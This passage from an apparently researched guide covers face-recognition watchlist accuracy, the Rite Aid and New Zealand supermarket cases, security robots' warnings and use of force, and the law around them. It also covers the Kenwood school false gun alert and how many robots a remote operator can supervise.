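1 − (1 − m)^N

For 2,000 faces, this is almost exactly N × m, or 0.2 per cent. For a million faces, N × m would give 100 per cent, while the full formula gives 63 per cent.

Both versions assume that the software compares the visitor with each listed face separately. Most one-to-many algorithms do, according to NIST, but a significant minority don't, and some of those keep their false alarm rate roughly level as the list grows. A client with a long list should therefore ask for test results for a list of that length. The rule also assumes that each visitor is scanned once, but a shop's cameras may scan the same person many times.

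### How accurate the software is now

The best software has improved a great deal. Hom, Grother and Ngan (2025), in *NIST Face in Video Evaluation (FIVE)*, tested 31 algorithms from 11 developers on videos of people who were mostly not posing for a camera. They reran footage from a 2015 test and set each threshold to allow a fixed number of false positives:

| Setting | Faces on the list | Hours of footage | False positives allowed | Missed by best 2015 algorithm | Missed by best 2024 algorithm |
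|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boarding gate | 48,000 | 0.3 | 1 | 9% | under 1% |
| Public space | 4,800 | 10 | 10 | 26% | 1% |
| Sports arena | 480 | 133 | 200 | 24% | 3% |
| Concourse | 48,000 | 48 | 10 | 35% | 5% |
| News footage | 935 | 12 | 100 | 62% | 20% |

These figures are for the best algorithm in each setting. A client's supplier may not have entered the test.

In *Face Recognition*, a 2026 talk on what still goes wrong, Patrick Grother, one of the three researchers, described enrolling his own 2004 portrait among 12 million other people's pictures. Current algorithms matched it to a 2014 photograph of him in full profile. But he showed that very low-resolution pictures can produce high similarity scores for two different people. Adding a blurred still from an old security camera to a watchlist may therefore do more harm than good, because it can match strangers.

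The errors also affect some groups more than others. In NIST's one-to-many tests, one algorithm gave false alerts for East Asian women about 200 times as often as for Eastern European women. For another algorithm, no group's rate was more than three times that of Eastern European women. Part of the 200-fold gap arose because the list being searched held about 3.4 times as many East Asian women as Eastern European women. Adjusting for that leaves a roughly 60-fold gap per comparison. NIST searched the list with good-quality photographs, so better cameras wouldn't remove the problem. NIST suggests that one cause is too few pictures of some groups in the training data.

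False matches mostly occur between people of the same sex and a similar background, so the number of false alerts also depends on who is on the list. In an invented example from NIST, a list holds 20,000 women and 80,000 men, and the software confuses two women once in 100,000 comparisons and two men once in 10 million. If 1,000 unlisted women and 1,000 unlisted men walk past, about 200 women and eight men trigger false alerts, although women make up only a fifth of the list. NIST advises owners to set the threshold for whichever group has the highest false alarm rate, but the software will then miss more people who are on the list.

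### Rite Aid

The American pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition in hundreds of its shops from at least 2012 until 2020. In December 2023 the Federal Trade Commission accused it of running a covert and badly tested surveillance programme. The case settled without a trial, so the account below relies on the agency's untested allegations.

Rite Aid hired two companies to help build a database of people it suspected of crimes in its shops, Supermarket News reports. The database held tens of thousands of images. Many were of poor quality and came from security cameras, employees' phones and news stories, according to Progressive Grocer. A shop that searched a list of 20,000 faces at a false match rate of one in a million would wrongly flag about one customer in 50, and poor images probably made the real rate higher.

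Rite Aid used facial recognition software without first testing or asking about its accuracy. *FTC Targets Rite Aid’s Discriminatory Use of Facial Recognition, Imposes 5-Year Moratorium*, by the American privacy group EPIC, adds that Rite Aid didn't train the employees who had to act on the alerts, and that it used the system disproportionately in areas where white people were not the largest group.

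Employees recorded thousands of false positives. According to the FTC, they acted on them by following customers around the shops, searching them, telling them to leave and calling the police. *FTC Bans Rite Aid From Using AI Facial Recognition*, a summary by the law firm Manatt, describes an employee who stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl after a false match. In another case, the software matched a Black woman to a picture that employees described as "a white lady with blonde hair". They called the police and asked her to leave before they realised the mistake.

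The software also generated over 1,000 alerts for the same person, nearly 5 per cent of all its alerts in a period that ended in July 2020. This implies more than 20,000 alerts in total. Nobody visits a pharmacy that often, so Rite Aid should have realised from the count alone that something was wrong with that entry.

Under its settlement with the FTC, Rite Aid agreed not to use face recognition for security or surveillance for five years, and to set up a monitoring programme if it later used such systems for certain purposes, according to Inside Privacy's *Rite Aid settles FTC allegations regarding use of facial recognition technology*. The company had stopped using the system about three years before the settlement.

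### The New Zealand supermarkets

Foodstuffs North Island, the company behind more than 300 New Zealand supermarkets, tried face recognition in 25 of them from 8 February to 7 September 2024. The Privacy Commissioner monitored the trial, ran an inquiry alongside it and published the findings in June 2025.

The Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *FRT Inquiry* (2025) reports that the system scanned 225,972,004 faces, including repeat scans of the same people, and deleted 99.999 per cent of the images within a minute. It sent 1,742 alerts, of which staff confirmed 1,208. The other 534, or 31 per cent, amount to one unconfirmed alert per shop every ten days, far fewer than the ten a day in the example above. Most alerts were real, partly because repeat offenders often return to the same shop.

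Two trained employees had to agree on a match before anyone acted on it, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner. Staff still approached nine people they had misidentified and asked two of them to leave, RNZ (2025) reports. If all the unconfirmed alerts were false, the checks stopped about 98 per cent of false alerts before anyone approached a customer. The true share could be lower, because some customers may not have reported a mistake.

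The commissioner found that the trial complied with the Privacy Act. The cameras scanned everybody, so the intrusion was high, but the safeguards reduced it to an acceptable level. Warner writes in *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* that the finding was "not a green light" for other retailers.

The commissioner also wasn't completely confident that the software treated Māori and Pacific people fairly, because its developers had trained it overseas on data that didn't include New Zealand's population. Consumer NZ's *Foodstuffs North Island’s facial recognition trial* says the company had gathered no evidence on whether its use of the software discriminated by race. Nine known mistakes would be too few to reveal a pattern, but the ethnicities of the people flagged in the 534 unconfirmed alerts might have shown one.

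The shops still use the system. Foodstuffs North Island's *Facial Recognition Technology Privacy Impact Assessment Report* (2026) sets out the current rules:

- Two employees must confirm that a person belongs on the watchlist and that the picture is good enough.
- Staff may not add anyone under 18 or anyone with a disability.
- Each shop searches only its own list, which keeps the list short.
- Offenders stay on it for up to two years and accomplices for three months.

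The shops have also raised the minimum similarity score for an alert from 90 to 93 per cent, slightly above the 92.5 per cent that the commissioner recommended. Foodstuffs calls this threshold an "accuracy level", which is misleading because it doesn't mean that 93 per cent of alerts are right. In the trial, which used lower thresholds, staff confirmed only 69 per cent of alerts.

An independent evaluator estimated that the system cut serious harm in the trial shops by 16 per cent and prevented about 115 incidents, such as assaults, or about one for every two million face scans. For the whole period to July 2026, the evaluator estimated reductions of 13 per cent in serious harm, 23 per cent in shoplifting and 31 per cent in people returning after a ban. Much larger reductions may not be possible, because repeat offenders committed only 58 per cent of recorded crime in these shops.

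Foodstuffs ran its system better than Rite Aid did, with shorter lists, better pictures and a second person to check each match. But it also had newer software, so we can't tell from these two cases how much of the difference in results came from the safeguards.

### What a wrongly refused person can do

A person refused at a staff gate can try again or ask someone to open it, if the client keeps staff nearby. A false match with a watchlist is harder to correct, because customers may not know that a camera flagged them. Rite Aid didn't tell customers about its facial recognition system and discouraged employees from mentioning it. The Foodstuffs shops, however, put up signs about theirs at every entrance.

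When a shop's face recognition software flags an innocent customer, it helps to find out why. The customer may look like someone on the watchlist, or the shop may have added an innocent person to it. In the second case, the software correctly matches that person every time they return, and two employees comparing the pictures will agree with the match. Only checking the original accusation can reveal the error.

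Foodstuffs lets people ask whether they are on a shop's list and request a correction or removal. A removal request should give the date and time of the incident and explain what happened, which is difficult for someone who wasn't there. Removal also doesn't help a lookalike, whose own face was never on the list. The shop would need to delete the entry that keeps matching them or replace its picture. Foodstuffs reviews its lists every three months, partly to find entries that cause too many false positives.

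A customer who is wrongly refused entry should also complain the same day, because the system deletes the picture that triggered an alert at midnight. This protects privacy but destroys the best evidence of a mistake. The company keeps a record of the alert for three years, but without the picture. The shop's ordinary security cameras record separately, so the customer can also ask for that footage.

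If the shop doesn't resolve the complaint, the customer can take it to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner. RNZ reported that a woman went to the Human Rights Review Tribunal after staff wrongly removed her from a supermarket in Rotorua. Remedies differ elsewhere, and the European Union has its own rules for biometric systems.

### When people let a machine in

Entry control can also fail because people let in a machine that shouldn't be there. *Piggybacking Robots* (Booth et al., 2017) tested this at Harvard University dormitories that only residents could unlock. An experimenter remotely controlled a small wheeled robot, which asked passers-by to let it through the door.

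| Condition | Let the robot through |
|---|---|
| Person alone, robot entering | 3 of 16 (19%) |
| Person alone, robot leaving | 4 of 10 (40%) |
| Group, robot entering | 10 of 14 (71%) |
| Person alone, robot entering as a food delivery | 16 of 21 (76%) |

In the delivery condition, the researchers disguised the robot as a courier for an invented company, Robot Grub. The numbers are small, so the difference between entering and leaving could easily be chance, but the effect of the disguise is large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation. Seven of the eight people who recognised that the robot might be a bomb threat helped it anyway.

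Researchers at Ghent University and the security company Kaspersky ran a similar test in 2019, though no exact replication seems to exist. Their robot waited by a secured door in a building in central Ghent and asked staff if it could follow them in. About 40 per cent let it through, and staff seemed less inclined to question it when it carried a pizza box.

Both experiments took place when few people had met a robot at their own front door. Familiarity could make people more careful, or less careful, especially in a building where a security robot uses the same doors every night. A client could test this by sending an unfamiliar robot to the entrance and counting how many people let it in.

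## How machines challenge people, and when force may be used

When someone ignores being refused entry, or is somewhere they shouldn't be, a human guard usually escalates gradually. The guard stands in view, then gives a warning, follows the person, blocks their way and, if all that fails, uses physical force. Blocking is already a kind of force, but it should be considered separately because a 420-pound robot can do it by standing still.

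Every patrol robot takes the first step by being there. Many can now give warnings, and some can follow people. Few block anyone's way, and the known machines that grab, shock or spray people belong to police forces. According to *Policing Police Robots*, a 2016 article by the law professor Elizabeth Joh, the Chinese patrol robot AnBot could seize people with a mechanical arm and use an "electrically charged riot control tool" on a remote operator's command. Isaacs and colleagues report that police outside the United States have also used robots that carry pepper spray, tear gas and paintballs.

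### Warnings in Atlanta and Tempe

On 21 May 2026, security cameras showed two masked men in the garage of the Columbia Crest Apartments in Atlanta, trying car doors and searching any car that opened. The start-up Undaunted, which guards the garage, sent two robot dogs. One followed the men. An operator used the other to tell the police what the men looked like and where they were last seen. Police caught one man in the street outside. The other hid near a trash compactor, where a robot kept him "at bay" until officers arrested him, according to Jalopnik's *Robot Dogs Corner Car Break-In Suspect In Apartment Trash Compactor*.

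"At bay" could mean that the robot blocked his way out, or only that he stayed hidden while it watched him. The difference matters because holding someone in place is detention, and a private company has limited power to detain people.

Undaunted's operators also give warnings. IBTimes UK's *New Robotic Security 'Dog' Patrols Atlanta* describes a clip that circulated in March 2026, in which two people who seemed to be breaking into cars ran off after a robot said "This area is restricted. Move away! Get back!" A property manager told the outlet that people used to sell drugs and break into cars in his car park after hours, and that occupancy has since risen to 99.5 per cent. A tenant said she no longer hears gunshots. These anecdotes are encouraging, but nobody has published crime counts from before and after the robots arrived.

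Undaunted's founder, Bryan Dinner, says that when his staff de-escalate a situation remotely, "nobody's in harm's way". That is true of the operator, but the suspect still meets armed police, and what the operator tells the police affects how dangerous they expect him to be.

Undaunted has promised that it is "never going to put offensive weapons on our robots", but it's unclear what counts as an offensive weapon. A loud noise can attract attention or damage someone's hearing, depending on its volume. Axon, the company that makes Tasers, bought a firm whose drones can carry a "sound distraction system". According to Isaacs and colleagues, the system emits five bursts of 165 decibels each, compared with about 140 for a handgun. A client who wants a firmer promise could write limits on sound and light into the contract.

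A Daxbot robot at IDEA Tempe, a mixed-use campus in Arizona, had much less success. It ordered a bystander to "leave the premises", and he outwitted it. A video of the encounter went viral and reached *America's Funniest Home Videos*. Adam Pioth, who posted the video and often visited the robots, told 404 Media that they later stopped shouting that he was trespassing. Instead they would "stop, look at me, and then just keep going really slow". The robots were gone by March 2026, and neither the campus nor Daxbot explained why.

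Someone who ignores a warning from Undaunted has reason to worry, because its robots can follow people and its operators can describe those people to the police, as the operators did in May. Pioth seems to have learned that nothing would happen to him if he stayed.

### Whether people obey

*Designing Authoritative Presence in Social Robots* (Rea, Lee and colleagues, 2025) warns that people may easily ignore a robot that doesn't convey authority. How a robot should convey authority is less clear, and looking threatening may not help.

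In a field experiment, two researchers from Sydney parked a PR2, a large robot with two arms, in front of a building's exit on two Sunday afternoons. It told everyone who approached that the exit was closed and that they should use another one 30 metres away. The researchers hadn't recruited these people or told them whether the robot had any right to give orders.

In one version, the robot held a sign saying the exit was closed and otherwise only spoke. Of 37 people, 29 (78 per cent) obeyed. In the other version, it had no sign but rose and spread its arms as people came closer. People rated this robot as more aggressive, and only 29 of 48 (60 per cent) obeyed. The difference could be chance, and the missing sign may explain part of it. Obeying was also easy, since it meant a detour of only 30 metres. A teenager would have a much better reason to refuse if a robot ordered him out of a car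 park where his friends were.

The field experiment doesn't support the claim that people obey a robot guard more when it seems human-like, although *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* (2025) cites this research as showing that. People who obeyed the arm-spreading robot rated its human-likeness at 2.74 out of 5, and people who disobeyed rated it at 2.55, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

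Other experiments on robot authority disagree. The virtual-reality paper's review describes one in which people were more likely to comply with a robot that seemed to have more authority than the experimenter. By contrast, Saunderson and Nejat's 32 participants trusted Pepper, a humanoid robot, more as an assistant than as the one in charge, according to Popular Science's *Do we trust robots enough to put them in charge?* Saunderson speculated that the men felt threatened by a robotic authority figure.

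There is no reliable figure for how many people will obey a security robot. A client could count how many people leave, stay or argue after the robot's spoken warning, and compare these numbers with those for a human guard at the same site.

### Whether people trust the robots or fear them

Several experiments have tested how people judge a robot that uses force on someone else. *Trusting Robocop* (Gallimore, Lyons and colleagues, 2019) showed 200 people a two-minute video of a robot checking badges at a secure entrance. The robot let two visitors through and told the third to go to the main security facility, but he looked confused and came closer to scan his badge again. The robot gave a final warning and then dazzled him with a strobe light. The researchers deliberately left it unclear whether the man or the robot was at fault. Women trusted the robot more than men did.

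*Trusting Autonomous Security Robots* (2021) used a similar video with 320 people and varied how reliable the robot was and what it said about its intentions. Reliability affected both viewers' trust in the robot and how trustworthy they thought it was, while its stated intentions affected only perceived trustworthiness. Viewers were more willing to see such robots used in military settings than in public ones. Lyons, Jessup and Vo (2024), in *The Role of Decision Authority and Stated Social Intent*, tested 340 people and found that they trusted a robot with benevolent aims more than one that aimed to protect itself, especially when the robot could make its own decisions.

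People who watch a video at home risk nothing, so their answers are a poor guide to what the man with the badge felt, and weak evidence that a supplier should make its robot announce kind intentions. Such an announcement could also win trust that the robot doesn't deserve. The supplier would do better to make the robot recognise a confused visitor.

For *Would I Feel More Secure With a Robot?* (2023), Marcu, Lin and colleagues interviewed 17 people in the United States in 2020 and showed them pictures of a Knightscope K5 security robot in places such as an airport, a playground and a residential street. Some women said they would feel safer with a robot than with a male guard in a dark car park, because a machine has no bad intentions. Others worried about who was controlling it. One person thought neighbours could use a robot to harass Black people, and another took the robot's presence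 as a sign that the area was dangerous. None of the 17 had knowingly encountered a security robot and none was Black, so the interviews show possible reactions but not how common they are.

In the most recent study, *Robots in the City* (2026), Jang, Lee and colleagues showed 25 volunteers pairs of edited pictures of Seoul streets and asked which looked safer. The volunteers chose a street with a humanoid security-patrol robot over the same street without a robot in only 28 per cent of comparisons (19 per cent by day and 37 per cent at night). When the robot was a small wheeled delivery robot, they chose the street with it in 59 per cent. Since the two robots differed in shape as well as purpose, the volunteers may have disliked the humanoid's body more than its job. The women also chose the humanoid slightly less often than the men did, which doesn't fit the American finding that women trust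 security robots more.

The researchers also gave the task to two AI models playing fictional Koreans. When both robots were options, one model picked the street with the humanoid in 4 per cent of comparisons and the other in 7 per cent, while real people picked it in 24 per cent. A client who wants to know how residents will feel about a robot should therefore survey them rather than rely on AI models.

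### What an owner may not do by device

In 1967, after repeated break-ins at an empty farmhouse they owned in Iowa, Edward and Bertha Briney rigged a shotgun to fire when anyone opened a bedroom door. Marvin Katko broke in to steal old bottles and jars, opened the door and lost much of the lower part of one leg. A jury awarded him $30,000, and the Iowa Supreme Court upheld the award in *Katko v. Briney* (1971). The court applied the rule that an owner may not use a mechanical device to do what would be unlawful in person. The Brineys could not lawfully have shot an unarmed thief to protect the bottles and jars, so setting a gun to shoot one in their absence was also unlawful.

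The Brineys lost because the law puts human safety above property. Their spring gun hit Katko, a thief, who was just the sort of person they had set it up to hit. A company selling an armed robot might argue that its robot, unlike a spring gun, can tell a burglar from a firefighter. That is a real improvement, but it wouldn't have helped the Brineys.

The rule doesn't forbid every device that uses force. If an owner could lawfully shoot an attacker to save someone's life, a court might accept that the owner could use a machine to do it. But clients often use robots so that nobody has to be on site at night, so there will rarely be anyone there whose life needs saving.

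The same reasoning applies to milder force. Owners may generally use reasonable force to remove a trespasser who refuses to leave, so a robot that gently pushed someone towards the gate might be lawful wherever a guard could do the same. But a guard who dazzled a confused man for scanning his badge twice would struggle to show that this was reasonable, and a company whose robot did it should have no better defence.

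### What reasonable fear means when no guard is in danger

Much of the law on force assumes that the person using it might get hurt. American courts judge police officers from the viewpoint of a reasonable officer on the scene and allow for split-second decisions under stress. Joh explains that, in practice, courts have often deferred to officers who said they feared for their lives, even when the fear was mistaken.

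An operator watching a screen miles away does not fear for their own safety. Joh asks whether the law should therefore allow robots to use force in fewer situations than human officers. She argues that if a robot is simply property, it should not be able to defend itself against a person, though she adds that courts might one day treat robots as more than property. Isaacs and colleagues argue more firmly that someone who shoots at a police robot hardly gives the police a reason to use force in return.

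They make a similar argument about searches. American police may pat down a person they have stopped if they suspect the person is armed, because a weapon could hurt the officer. They argue that a robot shouldn't automatically get the power to search people, because it doesn't need that protection.

Force may still be justified when someone shoots at a robot in a busy station, because a shot may hit a passenger. The operator could claim to be defending other people, and a court would have to decide whether the operator reasonably believed those people were in danger. The operator's view might be narrow or delayed, which makes mistakes more likely. But the operator can usually wait, back the robot away or clear the area, and a court could reasonably expect the operator to have tried these options before it excuses any force.

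A private security company would be in a weaker position than the police. Its guards mostly rely on the same rights of self-defence and arrest as any member of the public, and self-defence no longer applies when the guard is a machine.

### When a person may resist a robot

Zhu, Shrivastava and Johnson (2023), in *Grounding Robot Navigation in Self-Defense Law*, ask when a person may use force against a robot. American states differ in the details, but generally the person must reasonably believe that physical harm is about to happen, and the response must be proportionate to the threat.

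A person can usually meet the second condition more easily against a robot than against another person. People ordinarily may not answer a punch with lethal force, but a robot is property, so destroying it may be proportionate even if it threatened only a minor injury.

The first condition is harder to apply because the belief can be mistaken as long as it is reasonable, and few people know what a security robot can do. In one of the researchers' scenarios, a robot rolls quietly behind a tired person walking home at night. It keeps what its software treats as a polite distance, then speeds up to overtake. The person, increasingly frightened, might reasonably think it is attacking.

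People can also misread a robot that moves away. In one American case, the court found that a man who had kicked someone regained his right to defend himself by stepping back, because people understand stepping back as a sign of withdrawing from a fight. People have no such shared understanding of a robot moving away. The cleaning robots that Brown and colleagues filmed at an airport turned back into the path of people who had just made room for them.

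This right has limits. The harm has to be physical, so being filmed doesn't justify smashing the camera. The danger must also be present, so the right doesn't cover attacking a robot after it has moved away. A trespasser who attacks a robot because its warning annoyed him isn't defending himself.

Zhu and colleagues argue from general principles and invented scenarios, so a court may not accept all their conclusions. Still, their analysis gives clients a good reason not to let robots corner people. Cornering someone could amount to unlawful detention, and it strengthens that person's claim of self-defence. A robot can watch an exit just as well from one side, where it doesn't block the way.

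The researchers want robot companies to state publicly that a person's safety always comes before the robot's, even if the robot is destroyed. This would help frightened people know what to expect from the robot. It might also encourage some vandals, but a company could still pursue anyone who damaged a robot for fun.

### Whether anyone should arm them

In July 2016 Micah Johnson shot dead five police officers in Dallas. After negotiations failed, the police attached a pound of explosive to a remotely controlled bomb-disposal robot, sent the robot to him and detonated the explosive. It was the first time American police had deliberately killed someone with a robot. A person made every decision, so legally the robot was more like an unusual weapon than an independent guard.

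San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted 8–3 in 2022 to let the city's police use robots to kill if lives were in imminent danger and officers couldn't stop the threat by other means. After a public outcry, the board voted unanimously a week later to ban the practice, according to CNAS's *How 'Killer Robots' Can Help Us Learn from Mistakes* (2023). CNAS, an American think tank, mainly criticised the process as rushed and closed to the public.

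The Policing Project, a group at New York University's law school, wants a moratorium on all robotic force by police, including less-lethal weapons such as Tasers. Its proposal would also bar police robots from physically threatening people, and from deliberately touching or obstructing them without consent, except in search and rescue or to keep them away from a hazard. The group argues that weak oversight of American police makes robotic force too risky for now, and that a task force should study it first. These rules wouldn't bind a private company such as Undaunted, but a client could copy them into a contract. The rule on obstruction would then determine whether a robot may block a man it finds beside a trash compactor.

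Some manufacturers have set limits on arming their robots or letting them use force. Boston Dynamics has pledged not to arm its robots. iRobot partnered with Taser in 2007 to put stun guns on one of its models, though one of its vice-presidents said there was "no way" the company would let a robot use force on its own. Ghost Robotics has demonstrated a robot with a gun. Pledges can't keep armed robots off the market, because buyers can go to another maker.

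Supporters of armed machines usually have mass shootings in mind. In 2022 Axon announced plans for drones with Tasers to respond to such attacks, then paused the project without abandoning the idea. A drone already inside a school might reach a gunman before the police, without risking an officer's life. One person Marcu and colleagues interviewed liked the idea of bulletproof robots that could swarm a school shooter, partly because schools are enclosed and have similar layouts.

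The case for an armed drone in a school is stronger than the case for an armed car-park robot, because children's lives would be at stake. But the drone would have to arrive in time. The gunman at Antioch High School fired all his shots in 17 seconds, so a drone could have helped only if someone had seen the gun earlier or the attack had lasted longer. The drone would also depend on the alerts that send it. At Kenwood High School, armed police were sent to a group of teenagers after a packet of crisps set off an alert. An armed drone could have got there sooner, leaving less time for anyone to notice the mistake.

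### Whether fearless machines would use less force

Supporters of armed police robots argue that the robots would reduce violence because frightened officers make worse decisions. An officer operating a robot from a safe distance can hold fire when a situation is ambiguous and give negotiators time to arrive. The officer may also be able to use a Taser on an armed person, which is often too dangerous for an officer standing within Taser range.

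This is plausible, but fear is only one reason people use force. A former supervisor blamed ego and an aggressive company culture for Freddy Nelson's death in Portland, and both can influence an operator too. Operators may also find it easier to hurt someone they see only on a screen. Isaacs and colleagues quote a military drone pilot who compared his job to a video game and said it can get "a little bloodthirsty". When several people watch the same screen, each may feel less responsible, though the calmest of them may also prevail. The three scholars conclude that the question needs more study, and neither side has data from armed robots in ordinary policing or security work.

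Even if robots did use force on a smaller share of the people they confronted, they might use it more often overall:

uses of force = people confronted × share on whom the machine or guard uses force

Suppose a company's guards confront 1,000 people a year and use force on 2 per cent of them, or 20 people. Robots cut the share to 1 per cent, but because sending one is cheap and safe, the company now confronts 3,000 people a year and the total rises to 30. The robots would reduce the number of people subjected to force only if the company confronted fewer than 2,000 a year.

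Less-lethal weapons can also kill. Joh reports that at least 48 people died in 2015 in incidents where American police used Tasers, some after improper use and others because of health problems nobody knew about. Operators who think a Taser is harmless may use it on people whom a frightened guard would have left alone.

The best evidence that distance can prevent violence comes from police in Chula Vista, California, who send camera drones to emergency calls. When someone reported a man waving a gun, the drone's operator saw that he was holding a lighter and told the officers on their way that he was unarmed. The drone needed only a camera to do this, so the case doesn't show how the operator would have behaved if the drone had been armed.

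## How a remote human supervises the machine, and how supervision fails

The drone operator in Chula Vista could see what the man was holding and tell the officers in time. To do the same, anyone who supervises a security machine remotely needs enough information to judge an alert, which usually means a clear picture and some idea of what happened just before it. They also need time to look and the competence to tell a gun from a phone. If they decide the machine is wrong, they need the authority to stop it, and the order to stop has to reach everyone who received the alert.

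That last condition is easy to overlook because a single command can stop a robot. An alert sent to 15 phones is harder to stop, since any of the 15 people may act on it, as one did at Kenwood High School.

### Kenwood, minute by minute

On the evening of 20 October 2025, Taki Allen, then 16, was outside the school with three friends, waiting for a lift home after football practice. His coach had given him a bag of Doritos. According to the students' legal complaint, as IBTimes UK reports, Omnilert's software flagged the bag shortly before 7:04 p.m. and the company's monitoring staff approved the alert.

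The alert went out at 7:04. By 7:06 three people had reviewed and cancelled it: the district's executive director of school safety, a school safety manager and a county police officer who works with the schools. At least one member of the police department therefore knew by then that there was no gun. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives these times and reports that nobody took any further action in the Omnilert system. According to the complaint, the system automatically sent a cancellation notice to everyone who had received the alert.

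More than ten minutes later, the principal opened the original alert, a text message with a link to the video. She played the video and paused it to enlarge the image. At 7:17 she contacted the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school, and according to the complaint she sent him a screenshot. He called the local precinct because school hours were over.

The complaint puts the dispatch at 7:21. The first officer reached the school at 7:23, responding to what the district describes as a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon". The principal may have been much less certain. UA.News' *US students sue over AI weapon alert triggered by chips*, which summarises an Ars Technica article, says she wrote that the object "might not" be a weapon. If this second-hand account is right, her doubt never reached the officers.

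Allen told WMAR-2 News that about eight police cars arrived and that officers got out with their guns pointed at him. They ordered him to his knees and handcuffed him. The complaint says they handcuffed and searched his three friends too. It also says the officers already had the picture of Allen with the crisps but didn't look at it before drawing their guns.

One officer allegedly thanked the boys for not running away, because "that would have been a real problem". One boy's mother told WSVN she believed that staying put had saved their lives (*Maryland high students filed lawsuit after chips bag triggered armed police response*).

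### What the inspector general found

Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education investigated complaints from several people about the software and reported its findings in November 2025. The Baltimore Banner gives the fullest account of the findings.

The alert went to 15 people, 10 of them in the police department. The inspector general concluded that someone zooming in on the student's hand on a phone could easily miss the text message announcing the cancellation. The principal said she noticed the message only after she watched the video, tried to reach the district's safety staff and heard from the police that they had cleared the school grounds.

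Investigators found that attendance logs for in-person training were missing, and that the district had held only a few meetings about the alerts and had trained nobody individually. According to UA.News, the report found that this principal had no Omnilert training.

According to WMAR-2 News, the report also warned that the district loses control over an alert once the police are involved. At Kenwood, the district's safety team could cancel an alert within its own system, but a police dispatch based on a phone call was outside that system.

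Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, rejects the finding that the software showed no racial bias. He told WMAR-2 News that a white woman walking her dog on school property wouldn't set off a false alert, but a Black person doing the same would. He also asked whether the principal would have contacted the police if the boys had been white. The finding about the software can't answer that question, which is about the principal's decision. Davis said Allen is now in therapy and avoids the benches where the police found him.

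The district's main defence is that the software worked. Myriam Rogers, then its superintendent, told CBS News that the program "did what it was supposed to do", which was to raise an alert for humans to check. Under the plan, police were supposed to respond only if a human had verified the threat, but at Kenwood they responded after the district's reviewers had decided there was no threat.

Julian Jones, the county councilman who had asked for a review, said the school system and the police had shown him cases in which Omnilert helped prevent bad outcomes. The district's statement gives no details of these cases. A year later, the district still used the software in every school, according to TMZ's *Baltimore School District Stands by A.I. Gun Detection System After Doritos Mix-Up* (2026).

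The inspector general recommended that the district:

- review how many people receive alerts;
- have staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, so that everyone sees an alert in the same format;
- train executive staff and the police twice a year on what to do with alerts.

The district accepted these recommendations. It said it had retrained all its administrators and its police partners that November and had reminded school resource officers what to do after hours. Administrators who are worried about an alert must now contact one of two senior officials directly, instead of calling the police themselves.

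### Making a cancellation stick

The district says that principals and other staff receive alerts only "for awareness purposes". But a principal who gets a picture of what looks like a gun at her own school will naturally want to act, especially if nobody has told her what her role is.

Each extra recipient also makes it more likely that someone will miss a cancellation. If each person independently has a 5 per cent chance of missing it, the same arithmetic as for long watchlists gives a 54 per cent chance that at least one of 15 recipients will do so, compared with 14 per cent for three. Most people who miss a cancellation will do nothing, because they assume someone else is dealing with the alert. But the district has sent thousands of alerts, so even a small chance that someone acts on a cancelled one is worth reducing.

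The simplest fix would be to withhold the alert from everyone else until the district's safety team has reviewed it. According to the complaint, the district had configured the system to notify administrators and police as soon as Omnilert's staff approved an alert. Waiting for the district's team would have prevented the Kenwood incident, but in a real attack it could delay a principal from locking the doors by two minutes. A compromise would be to tell the principal immediately that an alert is under review and involve the police only after the safety team has confirmed it.

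The cancellation should also appear on the video itself, because someone watching it can easily miss a second text message. Matthews reports that Omnilert's notifications can include the alert's status along with the video and an enlarged picture. If the link had always opened the current version of the alert, with "cancelled" across the image, the principal could hardly have missed it.

Even that wouldn't help with a screenshot taken before the cancellation, because the status it shows never updates. The police could guard against this by calling the district's safety office before sending officers to an Omnilert alert that reaches them by any other route. At Kenwood, such a call would have reached people who had already cancelled the alert. If the office didn't answer quickly, the police would still have to send officers, but could tell them that nobody had confirmed the alert.

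The district says the principal didn't know about the cancellation. The students' lawyer, Lon Engel, told WMAR-2 News that she overrode it, and he asked whether she had the authority. A clearer display might have been enough if she didn't know, but if she did, the district needed a rule about who may reopen a cancelled alert. It would be sensible to have both, since a principal may occasionally know something the reviewers don't, such as that a student has threatened to bring a gun.

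Omnilert now says that "a canceled alert must stay canceled". That rule is slightly too strict, because reviewers can wrongly cancel an alert about a real gun. A principal who disagrees with a cancellation needs a quick way to make the reviewers look again.

Faster reporting will make reliable cancellations more important. Under a 2025 state law, Maryland is studying how schools can detect weapons and rapidly report them to the police, according to the Maryland Center for School Safety's *MCSS Interim Report 2025* (2025). If Kenwood's alert had brought the police in three minutes, the reviewers would have had about a minute left to call them off.

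### How many machines one person can watch

Time is the easiest of a supervisor's needs to calculate. The work that a group of machines creates each hour is:

minutes of work per hour = machines × alerts per hour × minutes per alert

Suppose each robot sends three alerts an hour and each alert takes two minutes to check. Ten robots then create 10 × 3 × 2 = 60 minutes of work, which fills the operator's hour. An operator kept busy 70 per cent of the time, or 42 minutes an hour, can supervise seven robots.

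The spare time is necessary because alerts don't arrive at even intervals. If they arrive at random and each takes exactly two minutes, standard queueing theory gives these average waits before the operator looks at an alert:

| Robots | Share of time the operator is busy | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30% | 26 seconds |
| 5 | 50% | 1 minute |
| 7 | 70% | 2 minutes 20 seconds |
| 9 | 90% | 9 minutes |
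| 10 | 100% | grows without limit |

An operator who handled alerts in the order they arrived could supervise no more than three robots and still meet, on average, Cobalt's 30-second target for serious events. Handling urgent alerts first would help a lot, but only if the software can identify which ones are urgent.

One real incident can also upset these averages. If an operator with seven robots spends 20 minutes following a burglar with one of them, the other six will send about six alerts in the meantime. A provider therefore needs a second operator who can take over.

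If each operator earns a guard's wage and supervises seven robots, round-the-clock supervision costs about $23,000 a year per robot, slightly more than the lease of the robot at San Antonio's airport. Halving false alerts would let each operator cover 14 robots, so better software could save money without making supervision worse. A provider could save as much by having operators spend one minute on each alert instead of two, and the client might never notice.

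### Why quiet shifts are also a problem

People are bad at watching for things that rarely happen, so an operator with one robot might do the job badly despite having only six minutes of work an hour.

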